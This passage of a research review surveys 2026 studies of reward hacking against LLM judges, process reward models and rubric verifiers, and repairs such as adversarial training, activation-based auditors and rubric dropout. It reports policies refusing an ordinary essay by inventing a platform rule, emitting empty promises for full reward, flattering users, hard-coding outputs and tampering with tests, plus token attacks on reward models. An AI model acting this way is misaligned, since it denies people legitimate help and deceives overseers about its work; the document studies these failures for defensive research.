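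LLM judges show a similar pattern to the early reward models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its 0-to-9 scores without reasoning first, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges. Most policies eventually got a perfect 9 from the judge they were trained against, but by the end of training the gold judge rated all of them poorly. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

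Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, obtained less discouraging results on creative writing. Policies trained with larger judges generally had higher gold scores, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The researchers also tried five strengths of the regularisation that keeps a policy near its starting model, and the weakest gave the highest gold score. Strong regularisation apparently prevented more improvement than it preserved over those runs of about 260 steps.

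Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But when Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score peaked around step 130 for a policy with 8 billion parameters, around step 320 for one with 4 billion, and near the end of the run for smaller ones. More capable policies may therefore find a judge's errors sooner, as Gleave feared. The comparison isn't exact, because Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues measured training steps.

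### When the gold judge has the same blind spots

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reason before giving a score, and at first these seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores for the policies kept rising along with their training scores, and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. A model trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that its response had ended, wrote that the refusal was correct, and made up a policy banning that request. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

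The gold judge gave such answers high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. GPT-4.1 also scored them highly. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The small judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, the usual hacking returned and the policies got low gold scores. The most likely explanation is that imitating the gold judge's reasoning gave the small judges some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool a small judge could also fool the gold judge. A synthetic gold score can only reveal errors that the gold judge doesn't share with the overseer.

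Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking of judges. At every size, their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered directly trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Five of those differences were clearly larger than the measured uncertainty. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes that also answered directly.

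In both studies, the winning judges were those that worked most like the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance could explain part of their result. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the direct-answer policies' stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the direct-answer policy's stories began with the same line, even though the gold score was high.

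In all these studies, accuracy on fixed examples was a poor guide to what happened in training. One reasoning judge that Raychev and colleagues trained was a better overseer at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Resistance to attack might predict hacking better than accuracy does.

### Attacks and training on the same overseers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution, with both fixed-input attacks and training against them. They studied three open mathematics models, Skywork-1.5B, Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the researchers used the estimate at the last step as the solution's score. Qwen-7B is designed to identify the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

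They began by editing solutions and measuring the change in score for the two larger models. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, barely mattered. When they changed the numbers in the question but kept the old solution, the score fell by 0.85 on average for Qwen-7B and 0.45 for Skywork-7B. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning cost 0.78 and 0.15. By these measures Qwen-7B was the more careful checker, but it had a weakness. Removing the question altogether lowered its score by only 0.07. (For solutions paired with the wrong question, the paper's text and its summary statistics disagree about which model did better.)

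Next they used the models' gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. They then tried the same tokens on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The table gives the average scores with and without 100 such tokens.

| Overseer | 2024, no tokens | 2024, with tokens | 2025, no tokens | 2025, with tokens |
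|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack had a very large effect on Skywork-1.5B, had a small effect on Skywork-7B and failed on Qwen-7B. Eight solutions per year is a very small sample, but the difference between Skywork-1.5B and the other two models is large.

Finally, Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems, using only an overseer's score as the reward. They did this with Skywork-1.5B and Qwen-7B as overseers, but not with Skywork-7B. They measured the true score by checking the final answers, so it did not depend on a gold model that could be fooled.

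When the policy was trained against Skywork-1.5B, its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. It wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. Against Qwen-7B, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9, accuracy below 4% and a 43% share of the gain due to style together, but the 43% comes only from the Skywork-1.5B run. To get it, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

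The remaining 57% of the gain persisted after rewording. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so this isn't evidence of better mathematics. It may consist of content that the overseer wrongly favours.

The policy had an unusually strong incentive to hack on this task, because a policy this small can solve almost none of the problems and so gets little reward for trying. AIME has 30 problems a year, and if the researchers used all of them, an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. A policy that could already solve half of the problems would have more to lose by giving up on them.

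### Whether attacks predict hacking

The token attack succeeded less often against Qwen-7B than against the other overseer, yet Qwen-7B was the less safe of the two to train against. Resistance to that attack therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy won't hack the overseer. Two training runs are too few to show that the attack has no predictive value, let alone that resistant overseers are more dangerous.

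The attack on Qwen-7B missed the weakness that the policy exploited. The attack added tokens to a flawed solution, and because a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, any remaining flawed step could keep the score low. The policy could leave out the solution altogether. For example, a solution whose three steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 scores 0.40. Replacing it with a single harmless sentence that scores 1.0 earns more than any repair that leaves a step below 1.0. The policy found nearly the same empty sentence as in the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues reported, and a test with empty answers might have caught the problem in advance.

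The two hacks also have different causes. Skywork-1.5B is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it gave high scores to solutions that almost always failed. This is overseer error, and the token attack had shown that Skywork-1.5B was vulnerable to it. Qwen-7B is supposed to find wrong steps, and an empty promise to solve the problem contains none. On that reading, its score was correct, and the policy exploited a gap in the specification, because the reward did not require an answer. A more robust Qwen-7B would still have given the promise full marks, but a check of the final answer would have given it zero.

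One case supports the claim that attackability predicts hacking through overseer error, but no experiment has properly tested it. Skywork-7B would have been an informative comparison because it scores solutions the same way as Skywork-1.5B but mostly resisted the tokens. A proper test would need many such overseers, attacks that can replace an answer as well as add to it, and policies strong enough to score well without hacking. The policies in these training experiments are all small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters in the 2026 studies.

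## Rubric-based training: overseer errors and missing criteria

One of Tiwari and colleagues' two training runs failed because the overseer misjudged solutions, and the other because the reward never required an answer. Rubrics make these causes easier to tell apart because the criteria are written down and a better judge can regrade the same answer against them.

For each criterion k, the verifier returns g_k, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_k is positive for something desirable and negative for something to avoid. The reward is

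$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric gives three points for asking where the patient lives, five for recommending a sound check-up schedule and minus two for telling the patient to stop a prescribed drug. An answer that asks the question, offers no schedule and leaves the drug alone earns 3 points for the question and 2 for avoiding the penalty, out of 10, so its reward is 0.5. If the verifier wrongly credits the answer with a sound schedule, the reward doubles to 1.

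### One policy, two verifiers

In a May 2026 study for the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, using a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in separate runs for medicine and science. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both subjects but costs much more to run.

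The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded answers but never supplied rewards. Because the verifiers and the panel followed the same instructions, their disagreements were about how to apply those instructions. One rule was that a criterion with several parts fails if any part is missing.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and calculated an *exploitation rate*, the share of newly won credit that all three panel members reject:

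$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

N is 1 if the training verifier credits a criterion that it didn't credit at the previous check. J is 1 if every panel member rejects that credit, so credit that even one member accepts doesn't count as exploitation. If the policy gains ten points of new credit and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

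| Subject | Verifier used in training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate could rise without the policy getting better at finding the verifier's errors. Suppose the verifier mistakenly awards four points in every interval. If the policy earns six deserved points early in training and two later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% only because real progress has slowed. Slower progress can't be the whole explanation here, because the answers eventually got worse. The panel's average reward for the medical policy with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

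The same decline occurs on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but these figures give about 20%.) The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Even the hacked policy finished well above the untrained model, so exploitation erased only part of its improvement.

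Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once, so luck could explain some of the difference between verifiers. The pattern under the weak verifier looks reliable, however, because policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and climbed by about 25 points. In *Rubric Dropout*, a paper about a possible repair, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as judge. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%.

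The strong verifier's results are more relevant to adversarial brittleness. The verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, looked accurate before training, and in five passes through the prompts the policy didn't find a class of answers on which the verifier's accuracy collapsed. The flat exploitation rate suggests that the policy wasn't getting better at finding the verifier's mistakes. A larger policy might still get better at this, as might one trained for longer with a weaker KL penalty.

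Some of the 15–21% may not be the verifier's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80.2, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. On this test, the strong verifier was about as close to the experts as the panel members that had marked it wrong. The answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the test can't show how well the panel handles the output of a policy trained to score well with a judge.

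### How the verifiers went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. One criterion from their rubrics can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma increases more than red-cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. (The answers described here are invented.)

In a *partial compound* error, the verifier marks a criterion as met when the answer satisfies only part of it. For example, the answer says that plasma increases more than red-cell mass but never mentions dilution. These errors made up 36.0% of the cases.

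In an *implicit-as-explicit* error (34.6%), the verifier fills in something the answer left out. For example, an answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the verifier treats it as if it had also mentioned dilution.

The remaining 29.4% were *imprecise verification*, where the verifier accepts a related statement in place of the required one. For example, the answer says that a pregnant woman's blood volume goes up, which is true and on topic but not the required claim.

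GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics. Their method may have hidden some differences, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe each failure in one sentence without mentioning its content, and a smaller model then sorted the sentences.

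All of these errors can occur on ordinary inputs, and a hurried human marker could make them. The policy gained by writing nearly right answers more often. Such answers are very different from "Thought process:" or the gibberish that outscored GPT-5. The weak verifier was already lax about ordinary answers before training began, so brittleness in the strict sense explains little of what the policy gained from it.

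### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many faults at once, which makes it hard to say which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from June, therefore planted known faults. They treat a judge's score J as true quality plus bias plus random noise:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

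In the experiments, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B applied the rubric, and its score between 0 and 1 was used as the measure of true quality. Two of the researchers scored a sample by hand, and their scores differed from the model's by 0.095 on average. A second copy checked for a single planted feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it found it. The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout.

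The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each feature twice, once on instruction following and once on medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to the first step at which the bonus made up a sizeable part of the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They repeated this with twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

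| Task | Planted feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Medicine | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medicine | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of seeing the feature in successful answers with those in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. Within each task, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces features that tend to appear in them, so the policy comes across the bonus sooner. They think the two runs without hacking had none because the planted features were rare in those tasks. Both explanations are consistent with how sampling works, since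 training can't reinforce what the policy never writes, but six runs are too few to rule out other differences between the features as the cause.

Rewarding self-praise lowered HealthBench performance the most. The policy trained this way scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained policy and 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias. The policies rewarded for particular words and warm closings scored 44.4 and 43.2, below the unbiased run but slightly above the untrained policy.

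This is stronger causal evidence than the Scale AI study offers, because the researchers added one bias and hacking of that kind followed. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary judges cause hacking, because the bonus of 0.5 is half the range of the rubric score and the policy could already write most of the planted features almost every time it was asked. The bias term also depends only on the answer, not on the criterion, so it can describe a judge that rewards flattery but not one that passes an answer that meets only half of a compound criterion. The two studies therefore mostly cover different overseer errors.

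### Noticing the decline without a better judge

In the Scale AI runs, the training verifier's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave the developers no sign that they should stop training earlier. Regrading every answer with three frontier models would have shown them when to stop, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy's own probabilities.

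They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. Then they calculate the log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers with the rubric in view (ℓ_rubric) and without it (ℓ_prompt). The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

It is normally negative. The closer it gets to zero, the more the policy's unprompted writing resembles what the policy would write if it could see the rubric.

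That is a useful target because the policy does much better when it can see the rubric. Even before training, the panel gave its medical answers 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria. If the policy starts giving answers that only satisfy a lax verifier, the gap should stop shrinking or widen again.

In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400.

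For a similar purpose, Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches the training logs. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate bias bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common it is and narrows down when it took hold. Over the six hacked runs, the best version's estimates differed from the reference dates by 120 steps in total, and it cost about five cents per run. A general coding agent using the same underlying model was off by 198 steps. Simpler monitors that read the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals found nothing in three of the runs. All six test runs contained hacking, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

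The self-internalization gap has a more basic limitation, because its target is an answer written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric leaves something out, the gap can keep improving while the answers get worse. With the strong verifier, the gap improved until near the end of training, and by then the medical policy had become worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

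Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the strong-verifier run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
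| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's lead reflects a specification gap: the rubric's criteria gave credit for things the answers did contain, but mostly didn't cover what had become worse. The lead held up when three other judges applied the rubric, so errors unique to the training verifier can't explain it.

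To see what the rubrics reward, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for being correct or leaving something out made up 8.6%. During training, the policy's success on the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the correctness and omission criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

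A rubric can reward adding a paragraph even when it is as likely as not to contain a mistake. Suppose the rubric gives four points out of 100 for having no mistakes, and the new paragraph would satisfy a criterion worth five. If the answer so far has no mistakes, adding the paragraph gains five points and loses two on average. After the first mistake, further mistakes don't lower the score.

The reversal may look larger than it is because of the judges' instructions. When the judges had no rubric, the researchers still told them in writing to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a short accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the qualities that the rubrics neglect, and no doctors made the same comparison.

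Overseer errors and missing criteria both contributed to the loss of quality. In medicine, overall ratings made without the rubric fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. If the verifier caused the whole difference between the paired runs, better verification prevented more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. These proportions are rough because each of the four settings had only one run. The remaining decline fits Beren Millidge's view that the objective itself is at fault.

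### Missing criteria, or the way they add up

The analysis of rubric weights is correlational. Answers became longer and less accurate while the policy satisfied more criteria about what to include, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on a better-balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports experiments that changed the reward directly, with three training runs per setting. It reproduces the reversal in medicine and attributes much of it to adding up the scores for individual criteria.

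When the reward is the sum of a rubric's criterion scores, a policy can make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting easy points on other criteria. A policy trained this way answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

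The researchers could see this incentive before training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test did not lower it. A simple paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so only the 7.3-point gain is clearly more than noise.

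They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with several versions of the reward. Coverage in the table is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
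| Ordinary sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups that also name serious failures | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, which counts against the idea that length alone caused the loss. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. With grouping, an answer that misses the key decision in a group gets no credit for the other criteria in that group.

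So the method of combining criteria matters, but more than two-thirds of the loss remained. Some of that may arise because the reward still adds the groups together, and missing criteria could explain more of it. The result for a single overall score doesn't separate these explanations, because a judge who gives one mark for the whole answer can also consider faults that aren't on the list.

Under either explanation, the problem is a specification gap, because the standard includes the formula as well as the criteria. Even a perfectly accurate verifier would have rewarded the long answer about the baby's fever for every minor item it included.

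The explanation also works less well outside medicine. In science, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points under the ordinary sum, and regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points under the same kind of sum, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why.

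## Attempts to repair the overseer or limit the optimisation

If brittleness causes reward hacking, a policy should hack less when developers make its overseer harder to fool. To test this, researchers have to repair an overseer, train a new policy against it and measure the true score. Better performance on a fixed set of trick answers isn't enough. For example, Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen-7B overseer resisted a token attack, but the policy trained against it still gave up on the problems.

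*HARVE* (2026) tries to repair reward models without retraining them. It finds the directions in which a reward model's internal activations differ between good and hacked answers. It then edits the last layer, which turns activations into a score, so that the score no longer depends on those directions. This improved the robustness of eight reward models on a benchmark with 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers. Testing whether a policy would hack the edited models less would require training one against them.

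### Several reward models instead of one

In 2023, several groups tried replacing the single reward model with an ensemble. Developers train several reward models, using different random seeds or parts of the data, and reward the policy with their average score. A more cautious version also subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, so an answer loses reward when the models disagree about it.

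Suppose three reward models each give a good answer a score of 7. An exploit that fools only one of them gets 10, 3 and 3. Its average of 5.3 is already below the good answer's, and subtracting the standard deviation lowers it to 2.0. But an exploit that fools all three models gets 10 from each, so it beats the good answer and there is no disagreement to penalise.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early results as slowing reward hacking without preventing it. One of the 2023 papers it cites, by Eisenstein and colleagues, is subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models that learn from the same human choices tend to make the same mistakes, much like the nine LLM judges that together were worth about two independent votes.

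Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in the order of their training data, and compared their disagreement with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, so penalising disagreement would mostly have added noise. It was −0.70 on answers found by searching for disagreement. Looking for large disagreements is therefore a good way to find bad answers that a reward model overrates.

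### Training the reward model on its own failures

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, collects such answers and teaches the reward model to reject them. Call the reward model under repair R₁ and a second one R₂. Reinforcement learning trains an attack policy to write answers y to prompts x that earn a high value of

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

The attack policy gets this reward only if R₁ scores the answer above the starting model's average on that prompt. Otherwise it gets much less.

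The researchers set λ to around 10, after rescaling both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 10, an answer that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −1 gets 11, while an answer that both score at 2 gets −18. The large weight matters because two models can disagree about a good answer when both score it highly but one scores it higher. With equal weights, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

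The researchers keep an answer if R₁ rates it above average and the disagreement is far larger than usual. They pair it with a better-than-average ordinary answer to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as preferred, without asking a person. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. They then attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

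The attack was very effective on leading reward models that hadn't had this training. For a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, in 100% of cases the reward model scored the attack's answer higher than the alternative and human judges agreed it was worse. The figures were 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B. Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model rewarded answers that only repeated the prompt, the Llama model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B gave high scores to text without punctuation.

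Policies trained only to get a high score, for three times as long as was beneficial, produced successful attacks in just 18% to 24% of cases. They often wrote good answers with oddities such as too much formatting. The reward models were clearly brittle, but ordinary training found far fewer of their errors than a search designed to find them.

To test the repair, Bukharin and colleagues trained new 8-billion-parameter policies on the repaired reward models. When the reward models were based on human preference data, the policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on conventional reward models. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward supplied both the training labels and the gold score, as in Gao and colleagues' design. The gold score showed little sign of reward hacking, though its peak was only slightly higher than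 before the repair.

The second experiment is better evidence for the brittleness explanation. Any fall in the gold score there must come from overseer error, and removing some of the errors prevented most of the fall. But the gold model is one of the three that the attack had fooled, so the gold score could have missed exploits that worked on both the overseer and the gold model.

Some of the benefit may not require adversarial examples. A simpler method, which uses randomly chosen answers to other prompts as bad examples, also defended strongly against reward hacking, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM. With more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs, the resulting policies got worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The full Adv-RM procedure took about three times as much computing time as conventional training.

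*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) varied the strength of reward models' adversarial training and compared the resulting policies. Policies drifted least from their starting model when their reward model had the strongest adversarial training, and most when it had none. An LLM judge preferred the policies trained with either robust reward model, but its preferences didn't differ significantly between medium and high strength.

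### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

A retrained reward model still has errors, and a policy may eventually find them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and add a second network, the Auditor. It uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

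The Auditor learns by competing with a policy called the Hacker. The Hacker gets reward for high scores from the reward model and for answers that the Auditor classifies as genuine. The Auditor learns to tell human-preferred answers from suspicious Hacker answers. An answer is suspicious if it outscores the human-preferred answer to the same prompt and its activations differ from those of the rejected answer in an unusual direction. The researchers also store answers that got past the Auditor, so that it can still detect old exploits as it learns to detect new ones.

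They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy from the starting model. If the reward model gives a score R and the Auditor gives a probability a, the policy's reward is

$$R \times a^{\gamma}$$

where γ sets how severely doubtful answers lose reward. With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one at 20% keeps only 4%.

Beigi and colleagues compared this with other repairs on three kinds of hacking: sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), overlong answers, and gamed coding tasks, in which the policy could hard-code the expected outputs or tamper with the tests. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer grew from 142 tokens to 341 when it was trained without a defence, but only to 157 when it was trained with the Auditor. The table gives the same model's results for sycophancy and coding.

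| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gamed coding tasks | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
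| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor outperformed a reward model retrained on the same Hacker answers, so better examples can't explain its whole advantage. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its reliance on disagreement between two reward models that share biases from their training data. However, they ran all the rival methods themselves and probably tuned their own method better.

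The new policy still learned to game the coding tasks nearly five times as often as the starting model. The Auditor had misclassified only about 5% of a fixed set of high-scoring code answers. The two figures come from different answers, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a detector's error rate from before training.

It is also unclear how much the undefended policy's gaming reduced its true performance. In the table, the policy passed more hidden tests than the starting model, but in the paper's discussion of a similar run, true performance fell below the starting level.

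The Auditor's protection depends partly on which exploits it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting padded answers, with a 75–77% chance of ranking a genuine answer above an exploit. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length did little better than chance on gamed code, at 58% and 55% respectively. Any monitor that helps determine the reward also comes under the same optimisation pressure as the overseer, because the policy earns more reward when the monitor misses an exploit.

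### Dropping criteria at random

Developers who use someone else's reward model may be unable to repair it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that they often lack its training data, which some defences require. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, works with any existing reward model and acts only during policy training. Such methods leave the overseer brittle but are meant to stop the policy from exploiting it.

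Rubric dropout does this for rubrics. Yang and colleagues developed it in response to runs like their medical one, where the stronger judge's score fell while the training judge's kept rising. At each training step, the method randomly removes a share of each prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, so they remain comparable. The next step uses a new random selection.

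Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change, on average, which answers have an advantage. If each criterion disappears with probability f, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, and the learning algorithm's rescaling largely cancels that. But dropping criteria does change how much the lead varies. Suppose two answers each lead by four points, one through a single four-point criterion and the other through four one-point criteria. At f = 0.5, both lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is two points for the first answer and one for the second.

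Training therefore gets a noisier signal about answers that succeed on a single criterion, which may slow a policy that relies on one easy trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of its effects. If this reasoning is right, dropout would do little to discourage a phrase that fools the judge on many criteria at once, because the phrase would look like broad improvement.

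The next table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies. The last column shows how well they held up after their peak.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
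| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped at each step. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained to define a good answer.

Random removal works less well when several criteria repeat the same requirement. With three such criteria, 50% dropout removes all of them only one time in eight, and otherwise the policy still gets credit for meeting the requirement. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping or keeping each group as a whole. They report that this raised the stronger judge's average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons.

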